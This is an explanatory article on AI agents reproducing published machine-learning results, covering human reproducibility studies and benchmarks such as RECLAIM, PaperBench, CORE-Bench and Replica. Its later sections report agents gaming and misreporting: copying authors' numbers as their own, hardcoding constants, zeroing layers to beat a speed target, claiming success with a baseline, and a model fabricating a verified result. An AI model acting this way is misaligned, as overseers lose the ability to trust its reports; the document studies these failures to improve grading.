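# AI agents reproducing published machine learning results

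## What reproducing a machine learning paper involves

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn a task from examples rather than from hand-written rules. Most papers in the field are empirical. They propose a method and report how it performed in experiments, usually in a table that compares its scores with those of older methods. Reproducing such a paper means obtaining a reported result again. Researchers do this to check whether the result is sound, and often to build on the method. Until recently only people did this work, but AI agents, which are language models that can run commands on a computer, now do some of it.

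Much of an experiment does not fit in the paper, including the code, the data, the configuration files that hold each run's settings, and usually a set of trained weights, the millions or billions of numbers that a model has learned and that determine its output. These are called artifacts, and the authors decide which to release. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) describes four common objections that organisers met when NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, began to ask for code in 2019. The objections were that some data are confidential, as in healthcare or finance, that some code is a company's property, that some experiments need so much computing that hardly anyone could repeat them even with the code, and that released code may contain mistakes, so anyone who runs it will get the same wrong result.

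### Three kinds of reproduction

How much work remains depends on which artifacts are available. Rerunning means running the authors' released code with their data and trained weights to recover a reported number. Retraining means using the authors' code to train the model again, because they released no weights. Reimplementing means writing the code from the paper's description, because the authors released none or because the rules of the exercise forbid using theirs.

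Rerunning a paper's code and reimplementing its method test different things and take different amounts of work. A successful rerun shows that the authors' files produce the reported number, but not that the code does what the paper describes. Reimplementing tests the description, and Raff (2019) argues in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* that a scientifically complete paper should pass this test.

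All three situations are common. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) built test tasks for agents from NeurIPS 2025 papers and sorted the papers in this way. Of 687 papers whose artifacts its software could check, 33% came with code, data and weights, 44% lacked the weights and 13% lacked the code. The remaining 10% either depended on something inaccessible or reported no experiments.

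The literature has no settled terms for reproducing a result. Pineau and colleagues call a result "reproducible" if it comes out again with the same data and tools, "robust" if it comes out again on the same data when the code is rewritten, and "replicable" if it holds on new data. Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?*, use "replicability" for a different team writing its own code, whether or not the data change. They reviewed 101 papers presented as being about reproducibility or a synonym and found eight topics, the most common being how to choose between competing models. The Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society in computing, swapped its definitions of "reproducibility" and "replication" in 2020 (*New Changes to Badging Terminology*). In its plain sense, "reproduction" means any attempt to obtain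 a paper's reported result again, which covers all three kinds of work.

### The steps

Suppose a paper proposes a new way of cropping photographs during training and tests it on CIFAR-100, a public collection of 60,000 small pictures in 100 categories. Its main table reports that a classifier labels 78.4% of the test pictures correctly when trained with the new cropping and 77.1% when trained without it.

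1. Choose the result. The paper has several tables, and the reproducer picks one number, the 78.4%, as the target result. How far a new number may lie from it and still count, the tolerance, also needs fixing now, before anyone has seen an answer.
2. Read the method. The reproducer looks for the type of network, the crop sizes, the number of passes through the training pictures, and the other settings that the authors chose by hand, which the field calls hyperparameters. Some will be in an appendix. Some may be nowhere.
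3. Obtain the artifacts. This means following the link to the code, downloading the pictures from whoever hosts them, and checking for weights. A dataset with the right name can still be the wrong version.
4. Build the environment. The code depends on dozens of other software packages, often in particular versions, and on a graphics processor (GPU) that those versions support.
5. Write or repair the code. If the authors released theirs, the repair may be as small as a file path that exists only on their own machine. If they released nothing, the reproducer writes the cropping method and the training program from the text.
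6. Run it. With weights this may take minutes, since the model only has to label the test pictures. Without them the model has to train first. Training involves random choices, which follow from a starting number called the seed, so two honest runs give slightly different scores and one run may not be enough.
7. Compare. Say the new score is 77.9%. That is half a point short, and the tolerance decides whether it matches. But suppose the classifier without the new cropping now scores 77.8%. The target number has come back, more or less, and the improvement that the paper was about has gone.

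These steps rarely happen strictly in order. A reproducer who gets a poor score at the last step has to go back to the text or the code, and a single missing file can be a blocker, a problem that stops all work until someone resolves it.

An agent works through the same steps in a loop. A language model alone only produces text, so it needs software, called a scaffold, that supplies tools, instructions and limits. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the output, and the model uses that output to choose the next command. Claude Code and Codex CLI are widely used scaffolds. Salunkhe and colleagues deliberately used a minimal scaffold. Their agents received the paper's source text, its supplement, links to any released materials and the result to recover, but not the configuration that had produced it. The agents had a command line and an allowance of GPU time that they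 could schedule as they chose. Each attempt ended in a written report, which a second language model, the judge, checked against the logs.

### How often people succeeded

A few researchers had measured how often people can reproduce papers before anyone gave people and agents the same papers to reproduce. In the largest attempt, between 2012 and 2017, Raff tried to implement, without using the authors' code, the methods of 255 papers published from 1984 onwards. Raff excluded any paper whose code was seen before the attempt succeeded. A paper counted as reproduced if Raff's own code confirmed at least 75% of its claims. Claims about speed only had to be confirmed to the right order of magnitude, so a measured speedup of 300 times would support a claim of 700 times. When no other criterion was suitable, Raff accepted numbers within 10% of the published ones. By these rules, Raff reproduced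 162 papers, or 63.5%.

Raff was more likely to reproduce papers that stated their hyperparameters and papers that took fewer readings to implement. The year of publication made no detectable difference, and neither did the release of code, which Raff did not look at. Raff reproduced none of the papers that needed a computing cluster. When Raff wrote to authors about 50 papers, 26 sets of authors replied. Raff reproduced 22 of those 26 papers, but only one of the 24 whose authors did not reply. Pineau and colleagues warn that authors who already knew their results would hold up may have been more willing to reply.

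The 63.5% success rate comes from one person, working on papers chosen out of personal interest. Raff made many of the attempts for a software library he was writing, and some of the methods were classics covered in lecture notes. Persistence also raised the rate, since one success took four and a half years of intermittent effort.

Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, think Raff's figure is probably too high. They took 30 of the most cited empirical AI papers from 2012, 2014 and 2016, and set aside eight that needed data or hardware they could not get. They spent up to 40 hours on each of the other 22, without contacting the papers' authors. They reproduced, at least in part, six of the seven papers with both code and data available and five of the 15 with only data available.

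Untidy code mattered little as long as people could read it, but problems with data were more serious. Five papers described a dataset that did not match the version online, four did not explain how the data was split between training and testing, and the team reproduced none of these papers. The counts are small, though, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap, at about 49% to 97% for six in seven and about 15% to 58% for five in 15. The team also finished every experiment in only three of the 22 papers, so "reproduced" here often means that the part they completed agreed with the original.

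A much gloomier result comes from Arvan, Pina and Parde (2022), in *Reproducibility in Computational Linguistics*. They drew eight papers at random from the 723 at a 2021 language-processing conference, EMNLP, that linked to code, and tried to run what the authors had released. Two of the eight worked. The other six failed at several different steps:

- One needed a file of word representations that was no longer online.
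- One trained properly, then stopped at the evaluation because it relied on an abandoned software package.
- Two came with no indication of which piece of code produced which result.
- One crashed after about an hour, once the team had corrected its syntax errors.
- One mixed up the processors that held its data and its model. The authors eventually sent a fix, too late for the team to test it.

Arvan and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if it produced any results at all. In one of the two successes, the model scored 5.81, compared with 33.2 in the paper. In the other, the team trained for one pass through the data instead of 200 to save computing, and still came within three percentage points of the published accuracy.

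The gap between two in eight and six in seven is hard to explain if released code is the only thing that matters. The choice of papers probably explains much of it. Famous papers have had many users, who find broken links and complain about them, while a random draw includes code that perhaps nobody outside the group that wrote it had run. Gundersen and colleagues also wrote missing pieces of code themselves, whereas Arvan and colleagues stopped when further repair would have amounted to a reimplementation.

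The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which Joelle Pineau started in 2018, is the longest-running human effort, but it doesn't yield a success rate. Participants choose a published paper, test its claims and submit a report for peer review. They claimed 173 papers to reproduce in the 2019 NeurIPS edition. In *ML Reproducibility Challenge 2022*, Sinha, Bleeker and colleagues (2023) count 74 reports, of which 45 passed review. Most participants that year were students on university courses, and they were free to reuse the authors' code. The challenge became an official NeurIPS track in 2026, and its site, *MLRC 2026* (2026), lists 16 accepted papers for a session in Sydney on December 10.

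A pass rate would mean little because participants pick their own papers. The organisers have also resisted the idea. In the blog post announcing NeurIPS's new track, *MLRC 2026*, they write that a paper is never simply reproducible or not, and that the best reports assess its claims one at a time.

### What authors release, and what that implies

Authors share far more code and data than they did when Raff began. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used language models to record what each of 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences documents. Among the empirical papers, the share with both open code and open data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024, while the share with neither fell from 29% to 4%. Conferences introduced reproducibility checklists, starting with NeurIPS in 2019, but the rise had already begun, and Coakley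 and colleagues found no sign that the checklists sped it up.

"Open code" in these figures means that the paper mentions a link. Nobody checked whether the linked code was complete or still available. *Position* (Wolter and Veeramacheneni, 2025) examined 1,008 code repositories linked from papers at ICML 2024, another large conference. About 95% had a README, the file that usually introduces a project and explains how to use it. Only 39.2% had either of the two standard files that list the software packages a project needs. A few projects keep that list elsewhere, but for many of the rest, anyone rebuilding the environment has to start by guessing which packages to install.

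Coakley and colleagues also estimate that the share of papers that would reproduce rose from 28% to 64% over the decade. They inferred these rates from documentation and did not test them by reproducing any papers. The calculation is short. It takes the two success rates from Gundersen and colleagues, 86% with code and data and 33% with data alone, and weights them by the share of papers in each group. Papers with private data add nothing. For 2024 that gives

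0.64 × 0.86 + 0.27 × 0.33 ≈ 0.64

and it is a coincidence that the answer equals the share of papers with both code and data.

The estimate covers more than 50,000 papers but is based on 22 attempts, all on highly cited work published no later than 2016. Coakley and colleagues call it highly uncertain and say they know of no better source for one. It is sensitive to the first rate. Replacing the 86% with the two in eight that Arvan and colleagues found gives an estimate of about 25% for 2024.

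## Setting the target and grading the attempt

The target result and its tolerance should be set before the attempt begins. A machine learning paper can report hundreds of numbers, so an attempt that misses one may well come close to another, and it is easy to decide that a score is close enough after seeing it.

### Writing down the target

Salunkhe and colleagues fixed one target for each of the 100 papers in RECLAIM, their benchmark (a standard set of tasks for testing AI systems). One of the papers introduces SharpZO, a cheap way of adapting CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, to a new task. Its target has six parts:

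- **Result:** 79.42%.
- **Metric:** accuracy, the percentage of test pictures that the model labels correctly.
- **Scope:** the test set of EuroSAT, a public collection of satellite pictures in 10 categories.
- **Configuration:** the SharpZO method on a version of CLIP called ViT-B/16, with 16 labelled examples per category.
- **Kind of match:** the new score must lie near the reported one.
- **Tolerance:** the authors' own if they state one, and otherwise 5% of the reported value.

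If any of these is left unspecified, an agent can substitute its own choice. Without the scope, it could test on a few hundred convenient pictures, and without the configuration, it could pick a larger version of CLIP that might reach 79% without SharpZO. The published number may come from one trained model, an average over several seeds or the best of many settings. Salunkhe and colleagues tell agents to follow the same procedure as the paper, since one lucky run is not comparable with an average of five.

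The benchmark uses the experiment in each paper that needs the least compute while still supporting the paper's central claim. SharpZO's takes about 13 minutes on one graphics processor. This keeps the benchmark affordable, but a success is little evidence about the larger experiments that papers usually highlight. Unlike the agents, the judge sees the configuration. It also checks the target against the paper, because the target can be wrong. If the two conflict, the judge follows the paper and leaves a note for a human to review.

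Of the 100 targets, 62 require a result close to a specific number, 21 require the new method to beat a stated baseline, and 14 require a score to clear a threshold. The 5% rule would be a mistake for a claim that one method beats another, since a method can score within 5% of its rival and still lose.

### How wide the tolerance should be

For SharpZO, 5% of 79.42 is 3.97, so the default rule accepts anything from 75.45% to 83.39%. Whether a margin of about four points is generous depends on how much the score varies by chance.

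As an invented example, suppose SharpZO's scores vary across training seeds with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. If the paper and the reproducer each report one run, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of √2 × 1.2 ≈ 1.7 points. A tolerance of one point would then reject more than half of faithful attempts, while a tolerance of four points would reject about 2%. If both sides average over five seeds, the standard deviation of the difference falls to √(2/5) × 1.2 ≈ 0.76 points, and a tolerance of 1.5 points would reject only about one faithful attempt in 20.

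The size of the test set matters as well. If a model is right about a share *p* of all pictures of some kind, its accuracy on *n* randomly chosen ones has a standard error of

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

At 79.42% accuracy, the standard error is 4.0 points for 100 test pictures, 1.3 for 1,000 and 0.4 for 10,000. Rerunning the original weights on the same pictures removes this error, so the tolerance can be tiny. The full error applies when the reproducer has to draw a new test set. Retraining the model and testing it on the same pictures leaves part of the error. If exactly one of the two trained models is right on 10% of the pictures, chance alone moves the difference in accuracy by about √(0.10/*n*) for *n* pictures, or one point for 1,000.

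One RECLAIM attempt shows how a small test set can make the 5% rule too strict. The target was about 46% on SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, and the agent, MiniMax-M2.7, got 39%. The paper describes 300 test questions, but the authors' file holds 200. With 200 questions, the standard error is about 3.5 points, while the 5% rule allows a difference of only 2.3 points. A model whose true accuracy was 46% would score outside that range on about half of all random sets of 200 questions. The agent's seven-point shortfall is two standard errors, which is suspicious but not conclusive.

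In other cases the 5% rule is far too loose. One attempt had a target of 98.89 for average precision, a measure of ranking quality, and five seeds gave scores between 98.88 and 98.92. The rule would have allowed a miss of 4.9 points, about 300 times the standard deviation between seeds. The rule can also be too strict. A paper in RECLAIM's small development set reports a score of 138.0 ± 88.1, and 5% of 138.0 is only 6.9. The tolerance should therefore be based on the spread reported in the paper or, if none is reported, on the spread the reproducer measures across several seeds.

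A loose tolerance does the most harm when the paper is about an improvement. One target was the perplexity of a language model trained with a technique called LayerNorm Scaling. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The paper reports 25.76 with the technique and 26.73 without it, a gap of 0.97. The agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, measured 24.93 with it and 25.07 without it, a gap of 0.14. The judge accepted this as a reproduction and noted the narrower gap as a minor deviation. But the 5% rule accepts anything from 24.47 to 27.05, which includes all four numbers, so a run without the technique would also have passed.

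RECLAIM's rule for comparisons requires only that the new method win, so 41% against 40% counts. But if two methods are equally good, a single run of each will put the new one ahead about half the time. A careful target would therefore specify the size of the gap, how much smaller it may be in the reproduction, and the number of seeds.

Uncertainty about chance also makes failures on the benchmark harder to interpret. In 76 of RECLAIM's 400 attempts, the agent ran the right experiment but its result fell outside the tolerance. Salunkhe and colleagues had no human reproductions on the same computers for comparison, so they cannot tell how many of these misses were the agent's fault and how many came from random seeds or hardware.

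### Four ways of grading

Papers differ in how they judge whether an attempt has met its target. CORE-Bench (Siegel and colleagues, 2024) has agents run the original authors' code and answer questions whose answers are already known. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) grades attempts against long lists of weighted criteria. Salunkhe and colleagues audit a single number. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) uses a set of tasks called Replica, in which an agent is asked to reproduce a figure that has been removed from a paper.

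| Benchmark | What the agent hands in | What the grader checks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench, Siegel and colleagues | Answers to questions about the results | Whether they match the known answers | Right or wrong |
| PaperBench, Starace and colleagues | Code written from the paper, with a script that runs it all | About 400 criteria per paper, arranged as a tree | 0 to 100% |
| RECLAIM, Salunkhe and colleagues | One number, with logs and outputs | How the agent got the number, and whether it is within tolerance | 0 to 10, with 8 or more counting as reproduced |
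| Replica, Falck and colleagues | A figure, with the code behind it | Five qualities, using a rubric that a language model wrote | Average of five scores from 0 to 1 |

Questions with known answers are the easiest to grade because a short program can check the agent's answers. They only work when someone has already run the code successfully. They also don't show how the agent got its answers, and CORE-Bench has had problems with both faulty tasks and agents taking shortcuts.

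**Rubric trees.** PaperBench agents may not use the authors' code and have to write everything themselves, which is too much work for a single yes or no to describe. Starace and colleagues therefore broke each of 20 papers into small requirements, with help from one of its authors. At the bottom of the tree are the leaves, each a criterion that an attempt either meets (1) or fails (0). Every branch above them gets the weighted average of the items directly below it:

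score = (*w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … ) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … )

where *s* is an item's score and *w* its weight. The calculation moves up the tree until it reaches the top, and the number there is the score for the paper.

The leaves come in three kinds. Some ask whether the code looks correct, some whether it ran, and some whether the results agree with the paper. Here is a small invented tree for the photograph-cropping paper described earlier, for an attempt whose training program crashes:

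| Branch (weight) | Criterion (weight) | Kind | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping (3) | The code crops pictures as the paper describes (2) | Code | Yes |
| | The crop sizes match the appendix (1) | Code | Yes |
| Training (3) | The program uses the paper's network and settings (2) | Code | Yes |
| | Both classifiers finish training (1) | Execution | No |
| Results (2) | Accuracy with the new cropping is about 78.4% (1) | Result | No |
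| | The new cropping beats the old (1) | Result | No |

The cropping branch scores (2 + 1)/3 = 1, the training branch 2/3 and the results branch 0. The whole attempt scores

(3 × 1 + 3 × 2/3 + 2 × 0) / 8 = 62.5%

without having produced a single number. If the training finishes and both results come out wrong, the score rises to 75%.

Only 566 of PaperBench's 8,316 rubric leaves concern results. In one set of runs from the 2025 tests, OpenAI's o1 averaged 24.4% while earning no credit for matching results. Starace and colleagues concede that a rubric that graded only results would be the most direct test, since replication means matching the results. They added the other leaves so that scores would rise gradually as agents improve. That is reasonable for tracking progress, but a reader who wants to know whether a paper's findings hold up needs the score for the results leaves alone.

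**Auditing one number.** In RECLAIM, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 judges the attempt. It reads the code, logs and saved outputs, finds the command that produced the reported number, and compares the experiment with the target's configuration. If the records leave doubt, it can write a short program to recompute the metric from the saved outputs, but it never repeats the experiment. Scores below 8 distinguish kinds of failure. A faithful run that lands just outside the tolerance gets 7, and an unchecked rewrite of the method gets 4. If the judge seriously doubts where a number came from, it gives a zero, however closely the number matches the target.

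Replica agents get one hour and a seventh of a GPU, often far less than the original experiment needed, so Falck and colleagues accept a faithful smaller version. A language model writes a rubric for each task without seeing the missing figure, which keeps the rubric focused on the paper's claims rather than details such as the range of an axis. A second model, which sees the original figure and can run the agent's code, scores how closely the agent's figure matches the original, how well it supports the claim, whether the experiment is the right one, whether the agent used its computing time well, and whether the agent behaved honestly.

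The score is the average of five equally weighted parts, so the figure counts for one fifth. An attempt with 0.2 for the figure, 0.3 for the claim, 0.9 for the experiment, 0.9 for its use of time and 1.0 for honesty would score 0.66. Falck and colleagues built the tasks to train an agent, and training works better when a sensible failure earns more than a careless one, but the average would be a poor way to decide whether a paper's result is correct.

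### How well judges agree with people

Starace and colleagues found that an expert needs tens of hours to grade one PaperBench attempt, while grading one with their judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, cost about $66. The saving is worthwhile only if the judge's grades roughly match a person's.

Both they and Salunkhe and colleagues measured this with a number called F1. It combines precision, the share of the judge's passes that people also passed, with recall, the share of people's passes that the judge also passed:

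F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is 1 when the judge and the human graders agree perfectly, and low precision or low recall reduces it. The formula excludes cases that both graded as failures, so a judge cannot get a high F1 by rejecting nearly everything.

PaperBench's judge had an F1 of 0.83 and RECLAIM's had 0.82, but the figures describe different decisions. RECLAIM's figure measures verdicts on whole attempts. Three people divided up the 396 attempts that got started and graded them without seeing the judge's scores. The judge accepted 73 attempts. If the people had also accepted 73, an F1 of 0.82 would mean that both accepted 60, the judge alone accepted 13, and the people alone accepted another 13. The judge's total can therefore be about right while a fair number of its individual verdicts are wrong. Because only one person graded each attempt, the F1 also doesn't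 show how often two people would have disagreed.

PaperBench's 0.83 measures the judge's decisions on single leaves, in hand-graded attempts at five papers. One wrong decision among hundreds hardly changes a score, but many wrong decisions may not cancel out. If an attempt meets 40 of 400 equally weighted criteria, and a judge is wrong on 17% of the met criteria and 17% of the unmet ones, the judge would pass about 33 of the 40 and about 61 of the other 360, giving a score of 24% instead of 10%. Real errors are unlikely to be spread so evenly, but the example shows why weak attempts are the most likely to look better than they are.

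The judge's accuracy also varied with the type of leaf. Its F1 was 0.94 for results, 0.82 for execution and only 0.72 for code, which earned the agents most of their credit. A judge can compare two numbers more reliably than it can tell whether a program is correct without running it.

Falck and colleagues asked twenty researchers with finished or ongoing PhDs to rank sets of three or six attempts from best to worst, which produced 117 rankings. They report that their judge agrees with these rankings. This agreement means that better attempts tend to get higher scores, which is what training requires, but it doesn't establish the score at which a result counts as reproduced.

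### Why an agent's own report is not enough

Asking the agent whether it succeeded is much simpler than having a judge grade the attempt, but the two often disagree. In the 359 of RECLAIM's 400 final reports that were readable, agents claimed 128 reproductions, and the judge confirmed 73 of them.

| Agent | Claimed | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 43 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 19 | 27 |
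| Qwen3.6-27B and Muse Spark 1.2 together | 66 | 36 |
| All four | 128 | 73 |

The totals understate the disagreement because unconfirmed claims and unclaimed successes partly cancel out. MiniMax-M2.7 made at least 33 claims that the judge did not confirm, and Qwen3.6-27B and Muse Spark 1.2 made at least 30 between them, so about half of all claims were wrong according to the judge. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had at least eight successes that it did not claim, so no single adjustment would correct all four agents' reports. One possible reason for the unclaimed successes is that only the judge's instructions include the 5% rule, so an agent that came within 4% may have thought it had failed.

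An agent can make a false claim in several ways. It can echo a number, presenting a figure from the paper or from a results file that came with the code as its own measurement. This was the main failure in nine attempts. Typically, the agent ran the right experiment and missed the target, then reported a better number from the authors' files. An agent can also report a hardcoded constant, which the program prints regardless of the data, or a proxy value, which comes from a real experiment that is easier than the one the target requires.

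Agents sometimes report a result that they got without using the paper's method. One paper speeds up a language model by replacing some of its attention layers, which relate the words of a text to each other, with a simpler calculation. MiniMax-M2.7 tried this and missed the target speed. It then made those layers return zeros, which is faster still, and used that speed as its result. It admitted in its report that this skipped the paper's calculation, but the judge still disqualified the attempt. Muse Spark 1.2 implemented another paper's training rule and scored 11.8% on a test with ten categories, barely better than guessing. It switched to a standard training method, scored 89.26%, and reported that it had reproduced the target of 79.01%. The judge found that it had in effect run the baseline that the paper argues against.

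Other false claims look more like confusion. Qwen3.6-27B had to test a method with one component switched off and reproduce an error of 3.25%. The paper's code read the word "False" as true, so the component stayed on. The agent worked this out but later lost track of it, and reported its 2.86% error as a successful reproduction that beat the paper's result. The paper reports the same 2.86% for the method with the component on. The judge marked the attempt as partial.

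Salunkhe and colleagues give their judge a set of checks that a human grader could use just as well:

- Search the code for the reported value. If it appears there and no calculation leads to it, it is a hardcoded constant.
- Compare the digits with the paper's. A match to many decimal places needs saved predictions behind it.
- Compare the dates of the results files with the time of the attempt, since an older file probably came with the download.
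- Count the saved predictions. Too few means that the agent tested on only part of the data.
- Read the command and the scoring code to see which model, data and metric the agent used.
- Recompute the metric from the saved predictions.
- Do all of this for the baseline too, because a badly run baseline makes any new method look good.

Recomputing a result can also confirm that an agent reported it accurately. Muse Spark 1.2 reported an error of 0.6166 for a forecasting model, compared with 0.617 in the paper. The judge ran the paper's scoring procedure on the agent's saved predictions and also got 0.6166.

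An agent that takes its answer from the authors' results file can get up to 4 out of 10 if it says so, but gets zero if it presents the number as its own measurement. Copying the number doesn't count as a reproduction in either case, because the file would contain the same number even if the paper were wrong. The judge gave 55 of the 400 attempts a zero for breaches of this sort, although every agent's instructions included a warning that an adversarial auditor would trace its numbers.

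These checks rely on accurate records, but RECLAIM's agents could edit the folder that held their logs, and nothing in the system would have detected a change. In PaperBench, Starace and colleagues copy the agent's finished code to a clean computer and run it there, so a results file that the agent typed out itself earns nothing. But a program that prints a fixed number would still print it. When PaperBench's judge grades a results leaf, it is given the main script, the log and the output files but not the rest of the source code, so it could miss a constant stored elsewhere. Starace and colleagues leave testing the judge against deliberately deceptive attempts to future work. They also searched the agents' logs for forbidden websites, such as those hosting the original paper's code, and disqualified 10 of 646 attempts for using them.

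Agents also fabricate results in ordinary research work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model family in July, reports that the company observed its largest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, "cheating on tasks and fabricating research results" when using it internally as a coding agent. OpenAI suspects this is partly because the model is more persistent at the highest reasoning settings. It describes the absolute rates of such behaviour as low, but gives no separate figure for fabricated results.

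GPT-5.6 Sol once edited a draft research paper to say that it had computed and verified an equation, when it knew that it had not. After someone challenged the claim, the model looked again and found that the script hardcoded the known target as the answer. The integral that was supposed to produce the result had never done so. Searching the script for the target value would probably have found the hardcoded value.

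## Rerunning released code

Rerunning released code requires less work from an agent than any other kind of reproduction, since the agent only has to get the code running and find the right number in the output. *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) tests this skill with tasks based on 90 papers in computer science, medicine and the social sciences. In September 2024 the best agent solved about a fifth of the hardest tasks. By June 2026 one agent had solved every task in a corrected version of the benchmark.

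### How CORE-Bench works

All 90 papers come from Code Ocean, a website where researchers publish their code with the data and a software environment in which it runs. Siegel and colleagues started from 5,090 of these packages and kept only Python and R projects that had a README, finished in under 45 minutes and gave nearly the same results each time. They ran each one and wrote 181 questions in total about the outputs. For example, an agent might have to report a model's test accuracy after its tenth pass through the data, or the label of a line in a plot. An agent solves a task only if it answers every question about the paper correctly, and each paper has at least one question that an agent can't answer by guessing.

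Each paper appears at three levels of difficulty, which makes 270 tasks:

- **Easy:** The agent receives the output of a successful run and only has to find the answers in it.
- **Medium:** The agent receives a Dockerfile, a set of build instructions from which a computer can assemble the software environment automatically, and directions for using it.
- **Hard:** The agent receives the README, the code and the data, but no build instructions. It has to install the software, work out which command to run, run it and find the answers.

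The hard level most closely resembles what a researcher faces after downloading a stranger's code. Siegel and colleagues set aside half of the papers for developing agents, leaving 45 test tasks at this level, each worth 2.2 percentage points of the score.

For the answer key, they ran each paper's code three times and calculated a 95% prediction interval, the range in which a further run should fall:

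mean ± *t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*n*)

Here *n* is the number of runs, *s* is their standard deviation, and *t* is a constant that depends on *n*. For three runs *t* is 4.30, so the tolerance is about five standard deviations on either side of the mean. But only 17 of the 181 questions have answers that vary between runs. For the rest, *s* is zero and the interval is a single value, so an agent can fail by reporting more decimal places than the answer key contains. This hardly mattered when agents rarely reached an answer.

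### One task from start to finish

In one of the hard tasks, the agent has to report a classifier's AUC, which is 1 when the classifier ranks every positive example above every negative one and about 0.5 when it guesses. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, describes how different agents handled the task.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4, running in Codex CLI, started with a folder that held the README, the code and the data. It installed the software, including PyTorch, the library on which the model is built, and ran the authors' demonstration script. The script crashed because a file path was too long. It loads data with 16 helper processes, which exchange messages through special files, and Linux limits the path of such a file to 108 bytes. The agent's working folder was nested too deeply to stay within that limit. The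 agent diagnosed the problem and set the number of helpers to zero, so that the main program loaded the data itself. The script then ran to completion, and the AUC that the agent reported from the output matched the answer key. The whole attempt took 69 messages. The repair changed how the program loads its data but not the authors' method, so the result still counts as a rerun.

Two other runs of the same task failed for different reasons, neither related to understanding the paper. When GPT-5.4 ran in CORE-Agent, the benchmark's own scaffold, the data folder was empty because its links pointed to a nonexistent location. The agent searched the web for the paper's results instead of repairing the links, and submitted an AUC from the wrong experiment. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 also found broken links in CORE-Agent, but it rebuilt them and passed. In Claude Code, the same model computed the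 right AUC but ran out of time before submitting it.

### From 21% to 95%

The best agent in September 2024 was OpenAI's GPT-4o in the CORE-Agent scaffold. It solved 60% of the easy tasks, 58% of the medium ones and 21% of the hard ones. Its score fell by only 2 percentage points when it had to run a prepared command, but by another 37 when it had to set up the software and find the command itself. Siegel and colleagues had made CORE-Agent from AutoGPT, an early general-purpose agent, by adding hints and an automatic check of the answer file. Without these additions, AutoGPT solved 7% of the hard tasks.

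In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) then tested newer models, all with the same scaffolds so that their scores would be comparable. On the public leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025 has 36% with CORE-Agent, and Claude Opus 4.1 from August has 51%. More reasoning did not help Opus 4.1, which scored at most 42% at a high reasoning setting. Claude Opus 4.5 also scored 42% when it came out in November, so it looked worse than Opus 4.1.

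Shortly afterwards the researcher Nicholas Carlini ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold, and it scored 78% on CORE-Bench. Carlini noticed that the grader had rejected some correct answers. The benchmark's team checked these by hand, raised the score to 95%, and on December 3, 2025 published a post titled *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

Opus 4.5 passed 19 of 45 tasks at first, 35 of 45 with the new scaffold, and 42 of 44 with the corrected grading, which also removed a task whose dataset was no longer online. (The post mentions eight regraded tasks, but the totals imply seven.) On these figures, about two thirds of the increase from 42% to 95% came from the scaffold and one third from the grading.

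The scaffold did not help every model, however. These are the leaderboard's scores before any regrading:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

Switching from CORE-Agent to Claude Code raised Opus 4.5's score by 36 points and lowered Opus 4.1's by nine. The newer Opus 4.5 scored nine points below Opus 4.1 in CORE-Agent but 36 points above it in Claude Code, so the improvement cannot be credited to the model or the scaffold alone. The team did not know the reason, but suggested that Anthropic might have tuned its 4.5 models to work in Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions had helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones.

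The split between scaffold and grading is also less certain than it looks, because the leaderboard gives a hand-checked score only for the Claude Code run. The strict grader may have rejected correct answers from CORE-Agent too. When Nadgir and colleagues tested Opus 4.5 on their corrected version of the benchmark, it scored 82% in CORE-Agent and 90% in Claude Code, a difference of three tasks. They had changed many of the tasks, so this doesn't exactly repeat the 2025 comparison, but the small gap casts doubt on whether the scaffold alone added 36 points.

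### Faulty tasks and shortcuts

Many of the benchmark's mistakes stayed hidden while agents were weak, because an agent that cannot install the software never produces a correct answer for the grader to reject. Once agents began to finish most tasks, Nadgir and colleagues checked the logs with Docent, a tool that uses a language model to flag behaviour described in a rubric. They also manually read the logs of every failed or flagged task.

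Failed answers were checked to see whether the agent had done the work properly, and passing answers to see whether it had run the code and made the right calculation. For every task, the downloaded files were also searched for answers already present in them.

They found faults in 15 of the 45 tasks:

- Seven had grading errors. In one, the same accuracy appears unrounded in a text file and rounded in a figure, and the key accepted only the rounded value.
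- Four were unsolvable, for instance because a dataset was no longer online.
- Three had a wrong or unclear question, such as one about the best accuracy on a test dataset that did not specify which dataset.
- One had a wrong answer in the key. The question was about the highest value on an axis, and the key held the lowest.

Twenty tasks allowed a shortcut, in which an agent could get the answer from a file that came with the code. Four of these were also among the faulty ones, so 31 of the 45 tasks had at least one problem. In one task, an agent could find how many counter-arguments of a certain kind appeared in a dataset by counting the rows marked TRUE in a table. Guessing could also succeed, as with a question about the label of a blue line, which an agent could infer from the order in which Python's plotting library assigns colours.

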